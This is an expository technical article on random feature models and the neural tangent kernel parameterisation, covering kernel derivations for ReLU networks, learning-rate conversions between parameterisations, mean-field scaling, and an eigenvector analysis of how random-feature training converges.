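# Random feature models and the neural tangent kernel parameterisation for studying overparameterised networks

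## The network and its two simplified versions

The random feature model and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) parameterisation are two settings for analysing large neural networks mathematically. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step until the outputs match a set of examples. Modern networks usually have more weights than training examples, so much older theory does not apply to them. Both settings address this problem, in different ways, by bringing the network close to a linear model, which is a weighted sum of fixed quantities in which only the weights change.

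### The puzzle

Theory has trouble with such networks on two counts: why training succeeds at all, and why the trained network then works on new data.

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so that it never rises above the straight line joining two of its points), suitably small steps lead to the minimum. The loss of a neural network is not convex. For example, suppose a toy network has output a·w, where both a and w are trainable, and is trained to output 1. Its loss ½(aw − 1)² is zero at a = w = 1 and at a = w = −1, but ½ at the midpoint, a = w = 0. General results on gradient descent do not rule out getting stuck at a point with high loss when the loss is not convex.

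In practice training rarely stalls, even when the labels are random. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, with random ones. A network with a single hidden layer of 512 units and 1,209,866 weights still fitted 99.34% of the random labels, though its test accuracy was 10.61%, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network fitted every training image and classified 50.51% of the test images correctly. A convolutional network trained on the true labels reached 85.75% on the test images without regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting).

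The fact that gradient descent can fit random labels rules out an easy explanation of why large networks generalise. Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training error and test error when training can reach only a small set of functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that if gradient descent reached only a small part of what a large network can express, it should have failed to fit the random labels.

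Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, describe a hypothesis for why training succeeds. When a network has more weights than there are examples, many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, and the set of these settings may pass close to most random starting points, so gradient descent has only a short way to go. They call this scenario essentially conjectural. Having more weights than examples is not enough for this, since a function may ignore most of its weights and respond to fewer of them than there are examples. The conditions are much better understood for linear models.

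### The network, the loss and the kernel

The network throughout is the one-hidden-layer network (many papers count the layers of weights and call it a two-layer network):

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x)

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of the m hidden units takes the inner product of x with its own first-layer weights w_j and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function σ, commonly the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). The output is the sum of the hidden units' responses, each multiplied by its output weight a_j, with the total scaled by 1/√m. The m(d + 1) weights, written together as θ, start as independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor 1/√m keeps the starting output at a moderate size however large m is.

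Given n training examples (x_i, y_i), the loss is the squared loss

L(θ) = ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)²

and the idealised training procedure is gradient flow, gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

We can replace the network with a linear model f(x) = θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of p numbers, called features, computed from the input. The model's kernel, k(x,x') = φ(x)·φ(x'), measures how similar the features of two inputs are. The Gram matrix K is the n × n table of kernel values k(x_i, x_j) for the n training inputs.

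If p exceeds n, many choices of θ usually fit the data exactly, and gradient flow picks out a particular one. Suppose θ starts at zero. Every gradient is a combination of the feature vectors φ(x_i), so θ always has the form Σ_i α_i φ(x_i). Requiring an exact fit then gives

Kα = y

which has one solution when K is invertible. The predictions are f(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i), and they depend on the features only through the kernel. This is also the minimum-norm interpolating solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. To see this, note that any other exact fit differs from θ by some v with v·φ(x_i) = 0 for every i. Such a v is at right angles to θ, and adding it can only make the weights longer. When training starts from nonzero weights, gradient flow on a linear model ends at the exact fit closest to the start.

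In a linear model, then, we know which exact fit is chosen, but not whether it will perform well on new data. Zhang and colleagues solved Kα = y for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2% with no regularisation. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. A small norm therefore does not by itself predict a small test error when the features change. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that such accounts describe a low norm as simplicity and then rely on the word, with no theorem connecting that property of a single function to performance on new data. The objection applies to any kernel analysis that stops at identifying the minimum-norm solution, because an explanation also needs to relate the kernel to the task.

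### The random feature model

The random feature model is the network above with the first-layer weights w_j left at their random starting values. Training changes only the output weights. Two lines show that it is linear in them:

f(x; a) = a·φ(x), where φ(x) = (1/√m) (σ(w_1·x), …, σ(w_m·x))

f(x; ca + c'a') = c f(x; a) + c' f(x; a')

The model is still a nonlinear function of the input x, because σ is nonlinear. But σ(w_j·x) is now a fixed feature, and the squared loss is convex in a. Everything in the previous subsection applies. The kernel is

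(1/m) Σ_j σ(w_j·x) σ(w_j·x')

which is an average over m random draws. As m grows it settles, by the law of large numbers, on the random feature kernel K_a(x,x') = E[σ(w·x)σ(w·x')], where the expectation is over the random w. Some papers call K_a the conjugate kernel.

Freezing the first layer also changes what counts as overparameterised. The 512-unit network on CIFAR10 has 24 times as many weights as training images. With its first layer frozen, each of its ten outputs has only 513 trainable weights (512 plus a constant) to match 50,000 labels, so the network can no longer fit arbitrary targets exactly. A random feature model is overparameterised only when roughly m > n, whatever the input dimension.

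With enough features, though, frozen random layers can show the same puzzling behaviour as trained networks. Zhang and colleagues passed CIFAR10 through a convolutional network with 32,000 random filters that they never trained, then solved the resulting kernel problem without regularisation. The test error was 17%, compared with 46% for a standard Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels. Regularisation lowered the 17% only to 15%.

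### The tangent model

The second simplification keeps every weight trainable and approximates the network. Write θ₀ for the starting weights. The tangent model is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network around them:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. The tangent model is linear in θ, and its features are the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀). For the one-hidden-layer network they come in two groups:

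∂f/∂a_j = (1/√m) σ(w_j·x)

∂f/∂w_j = (1/√m) a_j σ'(w_j·x) x

The m derivatives with respect to the output weights are the features of the random feature model. The first-layer weights contribute another md derivatives. If the first-layer weights stay at their initial values, the tangent model reduces to the random feature model, with no approximation error because the network is linear in its output weights.

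The inner product of the gradients at two inputs is the empirical tangent kernel:

K̂(x,x') = (1/m) Σ_j σ(w_j·x)σ(w_j·x') + (1/m) Σ_j a_j² σ'(w_j·x)σ'(w_j·x') x·x'

Evaluated at the starting weights, this is the kernel of the tangent model. As the width grows, the first sum approaches K_a and the second approaches the first-layer kernel K_w(x,x') = E[a²σ'(w·x)σ'(w·x')] x·x'. The NTK of this network is K_a + K_w.

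The empirical tangent kernel has a meaning for the real network too, without any Taylor expansion. Under gradient flow the chain rule gives, for any input x,

df(x)/dt = −Σ_i K̂(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i)

K̂ determines how much each training error changes the output at x. This equation is exact at every width, but K̂ depends on the current weights, so it changes during training in the real network. The tangent model keeps K̂ fixed at its initial value.

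"Neural tangent" has different meanings in different papers. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, use the name for the first-layer features alone. They treat the random features as a separate class because these have only m trainable coefficients, while the first-layer features have md. They note that other papers use the term for both groups together, as the definition of the NTK here does. A statement that "NT beats RF" can thus compare either K_w or K_a + K_w with K_a.

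### A model and a parameterisation

A random feature model and the NTK parameterisation are different kinds of thing. A random feature model is defined by which weights training changes. The NTK parameterisation is a way of writing and scaling a network in which training changes all the weights. The weights start with variance 1, the formula includes explicit factors of 1/√width, and all weights share one learning rate. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, point out that the network can represent the same set of functions with or without these factors. The factors change the size of the gradients, and so the path that training takes.

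A network in the NTK parameterisation becomes linear only as its width grows. The first-layer weights of a narrow network can change a good deal, and the tangent model may then describe it badly. The random feature model is linear at any width. Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020) observe in *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* that the scaling factor is unimportant for the random feature model, whereas the linearisation of the full network depends on it.

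| | Random feature model | Tangent model | Network in the NTK parameterisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable weights | m output weights | all m(d + 1) | all m(d + 1) |
| Linear in those weights | yes, at any width | yes, by construction | only approximately, at large width |
| Kernel during training | fixed | fixed | moves at finite width; constant in the limit |

Theorems "in the NTK regime" are usually about the full network (the last column of the table), and they work by showing that it stays close to its linearisation (the middle column). Proofs for the random feature model don't need this step.

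### Where the two came from

Early perceptrons already had random first layers. The mathematics of very wide networks starts in the 1990s with Neal (1994), who studied networks with random weights as a way of expressing prior beliefs about functions. Neal showed that, with normally distributed output weights, the random function computed by the network approaches a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity, which means that its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Since the a_j are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of this process is the kernel defined above, E[f(x)f(x')] = K_a(x,x'). Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, worked out the covariance for particular activation functions, which made it possible to compute an infinitely wide network's predictions in time of order n³.

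Random features became a working method as a way to avoid computing the full Gram matrix, which has n² entries. In 2007, a kernel classifier with half a million examples could take days to train. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, Rahimi and Recht constructed random features to match a chosen kernel. For a kernel that depends only on x − x', they drew w from the kernel's Fourier transform and b uniformly from [0, 2π], and used the features √2 cos(w·x + b). The product of a feature's values at x and x', averaged over w and b, is exactly the kernel, so a few hundred or thousand features can stand in for the full Gram matrix. On a census-income task with 32,000 examples, 500 features took 9 seconds and gave an error of 14.9%, while an exact kernel method took 7 minutes and gave 15.1%. On a forest-cover task with 522,000 examples, 5,000 cosine features cut the time from 44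 hours to 71 minutes but raised the error from 2.2% to 11.6%. A different kind of random feature, based on randomly placed grids, matched the 2.2% in 25 minutes.

Their 2008 paper, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, dropped the target kernel. It recommends drawing almost any nonlinear units at random and fitting only the output weights. It proves that the resulting test loss exceeds the best achievable within a certain class of functions by at most order 1/√n + 1/√m. This class contains only functions that place little weight on units that the random draw rarely produces, and the constant in the bound grows with the weight allowed. The guarantee is therefore weak for a target that needs a few very specific hidden units.

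Jacot and colleagues introduced the NTK in 2018, and reached it by way of a model made of random functions. They draw P functions f⁽ᵖ⁾ at random, with covariance equal to some kernel K, and train only the coefficients θ_p in

f(x) = (1/√P) Σ_p θ_p f⁽ᵖ⁾(x)

The derivative of the function with respect to θ_p is f⁽ᵖ⁾(x)/√P, which does not depend on θ. Gradient descent on the coefficients is therefore the same as gradient descent on the function with the kernel (1/P) Σ_p f⁽ᵖ⁾(x)f⁽ᵖ⁾(x'), which tends to K as P grows. When f⁽ᵖ⁾(x) = σ(w_p·x) and P = m, this linear model is the random feature model.

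The same calculation applies to a full network, except that the derivatives now depend on the weights, so the kernel is random at the start and changes during training. Their main theorems show that, in the limit of infinite width, the kernel becomes deterministic at the start and stays constant throughout training. Each hidden unit's response changes less as the width grows, but the changes add up across units, and the first-layer weights still contribute to learning through K_w. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents random features as the simplest model behind the NTK proof, and the NTK as a richer kernel that still belongs to a theory of fixed features. The constant kernel makes the limit solvable but rules out feature learning, the adaptation of the hidden units to the task, which Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical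 Physics*, regard as characteristic of networks used in practice.

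## Choosing the scaling and the learning rates

A wide network can behave like the random feature model, like its full tangent model or like neither, depending on the power of the width in front of the sum and the learning rate of each layer. Both affect training through the two parts of the tangent kernel, K_a and K_w.

### The two parts of the kernel

The tangent kernel has one sum for the output weights and one for the first layer, with no cross terms. In the first-layer sum, a_j is independent of w_j at the start and its square averages 1, so the limit simplifies to

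K_w(x,x') = E[σ'(w·x)σ'(w·x')] x·x'

K_w depends on the output weights only through their mean square, so many proofs that fix a_j at +1 or −1 and train only the first layer get the same K_w.

The split also shows what separate learning rates do. If the output weights learn at rate η_a and the first layer at rate η_w, the wide network obeys

df(x)/dt = −Σ_i [η_a K_a(x,x_i) + η_w K_w(x,x_i)] (f(x_i) − y_i)

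Setting η_w = 0 gives the random feature model. Setting η_a = 0 gives the network that trains only its first layer.

K_w is the kernel of a set of random features, the tangent features a_j σ'(w_j·x) x. There are md of these features but only m random draws of w_j, so they are far from independent.

For ReLU, σ'(z) is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so each tangent feature is linear in x where the unit is active and zero elsewhere. Since zσ'(z) = σ(z) for ReLU, moving w_j along its own direction has the same effect as changing a_j. The tangent features can therefore express every function that the random feature model with the same w_j can, provided no a_j is zero.

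### Closed forms for ReLU

For ReLU, normal weights with variance 1 and unit-length inputs at angle θ, both expectations have simple formulas. Sutherland (2024), in *Neural Tangent Kernels*, derives the one for K_w. The product σ'(w·x)σ'(w·x') is 1 when both units are active and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is the probability that w·x and w·x' are both positive. Only the part of w in the plane of x and x' matters, and its direction is uniform on a circle. The condition w·x > 0 selects one half-circle and w·x' > 0 selects another, turned by θ. They overlap in an arc of length π − θ, so the probability is (π − θ)/2π. Multiplying by x·x' = cos θ gives

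K_w = (π − θ) cos θ / 2π

K_a needs one integral over the same arc. Let the part of w in the plane have length r and make angle φ with x. On the arc, the product of the two responses is

r² cos φ cos(φ − θ) = ½ r² [cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)]

and it is zero elsewhere. Integrating the bracket over the arc gives (π − θ) cos θ + sin θ. The average of r² is 2 and the density of φ is 1/2π, so

K_a = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

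The two kernels differ by sin θ/2π:

| Angle θ | K_a | K_w | K_a + K_w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 10° | 0.493 | 0.465 | 0.958 |
| 60° | 0.304 | 0.167 | 0.471 |
| 90° | 0.159 | 0 | 0.159 |
| 120° | 0.054 | −0.083 | −0.029 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The biggest practical difference is at small angles. K_a falls below its peak by about θ²/4, whereas K_w falls by about θ/(2π), because the tangent features jump at the boundary where a unit switches on. If two training inputs are 10° apart and have opposite labels, the part of the error that separates them shrinks at a rate equal to the kernel at 0° minus the kernel at 10°. This rate is 0.007 for K_a and 0.035 for K_w, so training the first layer separates the two inputs almost five times as fast as training the output weights.

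Published formulas may differ from these by a factor of 2. Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, multiply the kernel by a constant c chosen so that c E[σ(z)²] = 1 for a standard normal z. For ReLU, c is 2 because ReLU discards half of the mean square of its input. Golikov (2020), in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory*, uses the same fact to derive the usual advice to initialise ReLU layers with weight variance 2/width instead of 1/width. Cagnetta and colleagues also divide w·x by √d, which suits inputs of length √d but is unnecessary for unit-length inputs.

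A finite network only approximates these values. At x = x', each of the two sums has mean 0.5 and standard deviation √(5/(4m)). The standard deviation is 0.035, or 7% of the mean, at width 1,000, and about 2% of the mean at width 10,000. Fixing the output weights at ±1 reduces the standard deviation of the second sum by a factor of √5.

### Small movements under the NTK parameterisation

With the factor 1/√m and one learning rate, here set to 1, gradient flow moves the weights of each hidden unit according to

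da_j/dt = −(1/√m) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) σ(w_j·x_i)

dw_j/dt = −(1/√m) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) a_j σ'(w_j·x_i) x_i

If the training set is held fixed as the width m grows, the weights start at order 1 and move by order 1/√m. At width 10,000, a typical weight changes by about 0.01. This changes each hidden unit's contribution to the output by about 0.01 × 1/√m = 0.0001, and 10,000 such changes in helpful directions add up to a change of order 1. Both layers contribute changes of the same order because their derivatives both carry the factor 1/√m.

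The same counting explains why the network becomes linear. For an activation whose slope changes smoothly, the error of the first-order expansion in one unit is proportional to the square of that unit's movement, and this square is of order 1/m. Summing over m units and multiplying by 1/√m gives a total error of order 1/√m. For a network that trains only its first layer, Sutherland bounds the error by a constant times ‖W − W₀‖²/√m, where W is the matrix of first-layer weights and W₀ is its starting value. W moves by a distance of order 1 during training, although its starting norm is about √(md).

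The kernel's size also limits the step size of ordinary gradient descent. On a linear model with the summed squared loss, gradient descent converges if the step size is below 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix. For ReLU and unit inputs, its diagonal entries are K_a + K_w = 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n and none exceeds n. Any step size below 2/n is therefore safe for every sufficiently wide network. If the loss is averaged over the examples instead of summed, the limit becomes 2.

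### The standard parameterisation with one learning rate

Most code has no factor 1/√m. The standard parameterisation writes the network as

f(x) = Σ_j b_j σ(w_j·x)

and draws the output weights b_j with variance 1/m. (It usually also gives the first-layer weights variance 1/d, for inputs of length √d. With unit inputs, variance 1 is the equivalent choice.) Since b_j has the same distribution as a_j/√m, the untrained networks have exactly the same distribution in both forms. Training treats them differently.

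Without the factor, the derivative with respect to b_j is σ(w_j·x), and the gradient with respect to w_j is b_j σ'(w_j·x) x. The empirical kernel is

Σ_j σ(w_j·x)σ(w_j·x') + Σ_j b_j² σ'(w_j·x)σ'(w_j·x') x·x' ≈ m K_a + K_w

The first sum has m terms of order 1. The second also has m terms, but each contains b_j², which is about 1/m. So K_a grows with the width and K_w does not.

A growing kernel forces the learning rate down. The largest stable step now shrinks like 1/m, so the rate has to be of the form η/m for all weights. Multiplying the kernel by this rate gives

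η (K_a + K_w/m)

and the first layer's share vanishes. At width 1,000 it is about 0.1% of the kernel at x = x'. Each w_j moves by order m^(−3/2), which is m times less than under the NTK parameterisation, while each b_j moves by order 1/m from a starting size of 1/√m. A very wide one-hidden-layer network with these settings trains almost like a random feature model, and it is possible to prove that its predictions stay close to that model's throughout training.

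Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization in Wide Neural Networks*, point out that this is the setting of a well-known 2019 proof by Lee and colleagues that wide networks train like linear models. The proof uses a learning rate proportional to 1/width for every layer, so at large width the first layer and the biases (the constants added inside each unit) stay effectively untrained. Applying the theorem to a one-hidden-layer network without biases therefore means using the kernel K_a, even though every weight is nominally trainable.

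The conclusion depends on the learning rate shrinking as the width grows. *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov, 2022) considers standard scaling without that correction. For regression, the outputs diverge as the width grows. For classification, the limit can still make sense, because the prediction depends only on the sign of the output or on which output is largest. In that case, the kernel divided by m starts at K_a but changes during training, so the random feature model no longer describes the network.

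Noise can have a similar effect. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, trained a one-hidden-layer network in the standard parameterisation with a penalty on large weights and noise added to gradient descent. The network's gradients turned substantially away from their initial directions. Without the noise, the weights stayed near their starting values.

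### Converting one parameterisation into the other

The two parameterisations train identically if the learning rates are right. Write b_j = a_j/√m, so that both forms compute the same function. A change in a_j changes b_j by 1/√m as much, and the chain rule gives ∂L/∂a_j = (1/√m) ∂L/∂b_j. Gradient flow on a_j at rate η therefore moves b_j according to

db_j/dt = (1/√m) da_j/dt = −(η/√m) ∂L/∂a_j = −(η/m) ∂L/∂b_j

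One factor of 1/√m comes from the change of variable and the other from the gradient. The first-layer weights are the same numbers in both forms, so they keep the rate η. The rule for one hidden layer is:

- NTK parameterisation: rate η for all weights.
- Standard parameterisation: rate η/m for the output weights and η for the first layer.

If the NTK form also divides w·x by √d, the first layer's rate in the standard form becomes η/d. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove the general version, in which each weight matrix gets the rate η divided by its number of inputs, and biases keep the rate η.

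Jacot and colleagues used a learning rate of 1.0 in the NTK parameterisation and noted that this behaves like a rate of 0.01 in an ordinary network of width 100, which agrees with this rule because η/m = 1/100. They also multiply the biases by 0.1. This factor enters twice, once through the gradient and once through the bias's effect, so the biases too have an effective rate of 0.1² × 1.0 = 0.01. The first weight matrix instead has an equivalent rate of 1/d, which is about 0.0013 for MNIST images, with 784 pixels, and 0.5 for their other test case, points on a circle in the plane. The equivalent rate for the later weight matrices falls with width, to 0.0001 at width 10,000.

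A penalty on the distance from the starting weights also needs converting, because ½β Σ_j (a_j − a_j(0))² becomes ½βm Σ_j (b_j − b_j(0))². Copying β unchanged into standard code therefore makes the penalty on the output weights m times weaker. The rule above is for plain gradient descent and changes with the optimiser. Adam, a common alternative, divides each gradient by its own recent size, so only the change of variable affects the output weights' rate, which becomes about η/√m.

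### Why deeper networks differ

A deeper network in the standard parameterisation does not become a random feature model when all weights share the rate η/m. Golikov's notes show that the gradient for a weight matrix is the outer product of the signals entering the matrix and the backward signals, which are the derivatives with respect to the units it feeds. The matrix's part of the tangent kernel is therefore a product of two inner products, one for each kind of signal. Under standard scaling the backward inner product is of order 1 for every matrix, so the size of each part depends on how many signals enter the matrix. A matrix between two hidden layers receives m signals, and its part grows like m, as the output layer's does. The first matrix receives only the input x, so its part stays at order 1. Multiplying every part by η/m therefore removes the first matrix's part in the limit of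 large m and keeps all the others.

The recursion that Jacot and colleagues give for the infinite-width kernel makes this concrete. Leaving out biases and taking unit inputs, it starts from Θ₁ = x·x' and adds a layer at a time:

Θ_{ℓ+1} = Θ_ℓ Σ'_{ℓ+1} + Σ_{ℓ+1}

Here Σ_{ℓ+1} is the covariance between the layer ℓ + 1 signals for the two inputs, and Σ'_{ℓ+1} is the same expectation with the activation replaced by its derivative. The second term comes from training the newest weight matrix, and the first from training the earlier ones. With one hidden layer, Σ₂ = K_a and Θ₁Σ'₂ = K_w. Freezing the first matrix is equivalent to setting Θ₁ = 0. The kernel for one hidden layer is then Θ₂ = K_a, the random feature kernel, but for two hidden layers it is Θ₃ = K_aΣ'₃ + Σ₃, because the middle matrix is still trained.

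Freezing the first weight matrix has less effect in deeper networks. In a ReLU network with weight variance 2/width, every weight matrix contributes equally to the kernel at x = x'. Freezing the first matrix therefore removes half of the kernel's value there with one hidden layer, but only one eleventh with ten. A random-feature result for a standard one-hidden-layer network thus does not extend to deep networks by adding layers, although a deep network with this single rate still has a fixed kernel at infinite width.

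### The mean-field scaling

All the settings so far freeze the features at large width. Changing the factor in front of the sum to 1/m gives the mean-field scaling, under which they keep moving:

f(x) = (1/m) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x)

The power of m in front of the sum determines how far the weights must move during training. With a factor of m^(−c) and the weights' initial variance kept at 1, training still has to change the output by an amount of order 1. Each of the m units contributes to this change with a factor of m^(−c), so its weights must move by about m^(c−1). For c = ½ that is 1/√m, as before, and for any c below 1 the movement still tends to zero as the width grows. At c = 1 it is of order 1, as large as the weights themselves, and σ(w_j·x) changes substantially. Changing the learning rate cannot prevent this, because it affects how long the movement takes but not how far the weights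 must go.

The derivatives are now of order 1/m, so the empirical kernel is (K_a + K_w)/m at the start, and the learning rate has to scale as ηm to keep the training time independent of the width. The initial output is of order 1/√m, close to zero. The name "mean-field" comes from physics, where such theories describe many particles through their overall distribution. Here the particles are the hidden units, each with its own pair (a_j, w_j), and the theory describes how their distribution evolves during training.

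A small example with an exact solution shows the transition. Xu and Ziyin (2024), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, study a one-hidden-layer network with no nonlinearity, a factor γ in front of the sum and inputs that all lie on one line. They solve its gradient flow at every width and find that the speed of learning obeys

speed² = A γ² + B (γ²m)²

where A depends on the target and B on the initial weights, and both also depend on the inputs and the learning rates. The first term comes from feature learning and the second from learning with a fixed kernel. With γ = 1/√m the terms are of order 1/m and 1, so the kernel term wins at large width. With γ = 1/m both are of order 1/m², and feature learning keeps its share however wide the network is.

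The solution also gives a measurable sign of feature learning. The output weights and the first-layer weights remain almost at right angles in the kernel case, as random vectors are, but in the feature-learning case they turn towards each other by an amount that does not vanish with the width. Xu and Ziyin trained networks of width 10,000 with ReLU, sigmoid and other activations, which behaved qualitatively the same way. The formula covers only linear networks with one-dimensional data, so it supports the scaling argument but does not predict how much a realistic network's features will move.

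Mean-field networks are harder to analyse than the others because no fixed kernel describes them. Tsipory and colleagues report that finite-width guarantees usually require restrictive assumptions. They also report that the theory is largely limited to networks with two or three layers of weights, because the dynamics may freeze in deeper ones. They add that the mean-field scaling may not explain practical deep learning either, since common software such as PyTorch uses the standard parameterisation by default.

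### Starting from a zero output

At initialisation, a network in the NTK parameterisation computes a random function. For ReLU and a unit input, its variance is K_a(x,x) = ½, so its typical size is about 0.7, comparable to labels of ±1. Training moves the weights no further than an exact fit requires, so it corrects the random function at the training inputs but leaves some of it in the predictions elsewhere. Several methods can remove it, with different side effects.

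Setting the output weights to zero at initialisation is harmless in a random feature model, whose features do not depend on a, but it changes the kernel of the full network. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that the first layer's gradient, which is proportional to a_j, is zero at the start, so K_w vanishes and the kernel is K_a. The output weights grow only to order 1/√m during training, so K_w stays negligible. A network initialised this way is therefore in effect a random feature model, even if it is described as "in the NTK regime".

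Cagnetta and colleagues initialise two identical networks of width m/2, take the difference of their outputs, and train both. The initial output is exactly zero, and the kernel keeps both K_a and K_w because squaring removes the minus sign. However, the combined network starts with only m/2 different hidden units, so its kernel is as noisy as that of a network half as wide. If the first layer stays frozen, the duplicate units stay identical, and a random feature model with this initialisation needs roughly m > 2n, rather than m > n, to fit arbitrary labels.

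**Subtracting a frozen copy.** Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues instead train f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀), where θ₀ is the starting weights. The subtracted term does not depend on θ, so the gradients and the kernel are unchanged, and all m units are different. This requires storing the weights twice and evaluating the network one extra time. The starting function can also be any chosen function instead of zero. On Kin8nm, a regression dataset, one wide network with a zero start and a penalty on the distance from θ₀ had a test error of 0.099, compared with 0.104 for an average of five wide networks and 0.788 for a wide network without the penalty. The last comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting output, because the penalty also protects against noise in the labels.

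Sutherland mentions multiplying the network by a small number ε. This scales the initial output by ε and the kernel by ε², so the learning rate must rise by a factor of 1/ε² to compensate. The weights then move by about 1/(ε√m) instead of 1/√m. With ε = 0.1, the weights of a network of width 10,000 move as far as those of an ordinary network of width 100. Choosing ε = 1/√m gives exactly the mean-field scaling. A small ε can therefore take a network out of the regime it was meant to simplify.

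Penalising the distance from θ₀ keeps a wide network close to its tangent model, but ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. Under gradient flow, weight decay eventually drives the output of an infinitely wide network to zero. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues recount this result from earlier work.

The table below compares the settings as m grows, for one hidden layer, unit inputs, the squared loss and a fixed training set. The rates are for plain gradient descent, with η independent of the width.

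| Setting | Factor before the sum | Rate for output weights | Rate for first layer | Kernel that governs training | Movement of each w_j | Do the features move at large width? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random feature model | 1/√m | η | 0 | K_a | none | no |
| NTK parameterisation | 1/√m | η | η | K_a + K_w | 1/√m | no |
| NTK parameterisation, output weights start at zero | 1/√m | η | η | K_a | 1/m | no |
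| Standard, one rate | 1 | η/m | η/m | K_a | m^(−3/2) | no |
| Standard, layerwise rates | 1 | η/m | η | K_a + K_w | 1/√m | no |
| Mean-field | 1/m | ηm | ηm | K_a + K_w at the start, then changing | order 1 | yes |

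## Solving the training of the random feature model

Of the settings compared so far, only the random feature model has a kernel that stays exactly fixed at finite width, so linear algebra is enough to solve its training.

### From weights to errors

Let Φ be the n × m table with entries σ(w_j·x_i)/√m, one row per training example. The outputs on the training set are Φa, and the residuals r = Φa − y are the errors. Gradient flow on the loss ½‖r‖² moves the output weights according to

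da/dt = −Φᵀr

The first layer is frozen, so Φ is constant, and multiplying both sides by Φ gives an equation for the residuals alone:

dr/dt = −ΦΦᵀr = −Kr

K = ΦΦᵀ is the Gram matrix of the model with m units. It is symmetric, so it has n perpendicular eigenvectors u_i of length 1, with eigenvalues λ_i ≥ 0. Along each eigenvector the equation involves a single number, which decays exponentially:

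u_i·r(t) = e^(−λ_i t) u_i·r(0)

Each eigenvector of the Gram matrix is a pattern of errors across the training set, and its eigenvalue is the rate at which training removes that pattern. For the earlier example of two inputs 10° apart, the random feature kernel gives a Gram matrix with 0.500 on the diagonal and 0.493 off it. The pattern (1, 1), an error that both examples share, has eigenvalue 0.993 and halves every 0.7 units of time. The pattern (1, −1), a difference between the two errors, has eigenvalue 0.0073 and halves every 95 units.

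For a new input x, let k(x) be the list of its kernel values with the n training inputs. If the weights start at zero, the prediction at time t is

f_t(x) = Σ_i [(1 − e^(−λ_i t))/λ_i] (u_i·y) (u_i·k(x))

This derivation does not require m to be large, so the formulas hold for 50 hidden units as well as for 50,000. The width affects them only through the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K.

### The largest stable step and the final weights

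One step of ordinary gradient descent with step size η replaces r by (I − ηK)r, which multiplies the error along u_i by 1 − ηλ_i. The error along every u_i with a nonzero eigenvalue therefore shrinks if and only if η is below the limit given earlier, 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. If η is between 1/λ_max and 2/λ_max, the error along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_max changes sign at each step but still shrinks. The safe step size is about 4/n here, compared with 2/n for the full ReLU network, because the diagonal of K is close to ½ instead of 1.

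The step size η = 2/(λ_min + λ_max) makes the slowest-decaying error shrink as quickly as possible. Each step then multiplies that error by 1 − 2/(1 + κ), where κ = λ_max/λ_min is the condition number. For the two inputs above, κ is 136, so even the best fixed step size removes only 1.5% of that error per step. Convergence can be far slower on real data. In *Over-parametrized Neural Networks as Under-determined Linear Systems*, Benson, Damle and Townsend (2020) trained the output weights on 97 medical records with a width of 200n. Training took over a million steps to converge with ReLU, and had not converged after 10 million with a smooth variant called swish. It took tens of thousands with an activation function they designed to keep κ small.

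Starting from zero, the weights follow

a(t) = Σ_i [(1 − e^(−λ_i t))/√λ_i] (u_i·y) v_i

where the v_i = Φᵀu_i/√λ_i are perpendicular directions of length 1 in weight space. If K is invertible, the limit is ΦᵀK⁻¹y, the minimum-norm fit, and gradient descent reaches the same limit for any step size below 2/λ_max. From another start, the part of a(0) at right angles to every v_i never changes. It has no effect on the training outputs but does affect predictions on new inputs.

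### How wide the model must be

K is n × n but has rank at most m. If m is below n, at least n − m eigenvalues are zero, and the errors along those eigenvectors never shrink. Training converges to the least-squares fit, which has a loss above zero for most labels. When the labels are pure noise, the model can remove on average only a fraction m/n of the label vector's squared length. This fraction is about 1% for the 512-unit network on CIFAR10 with its first layer frozen.

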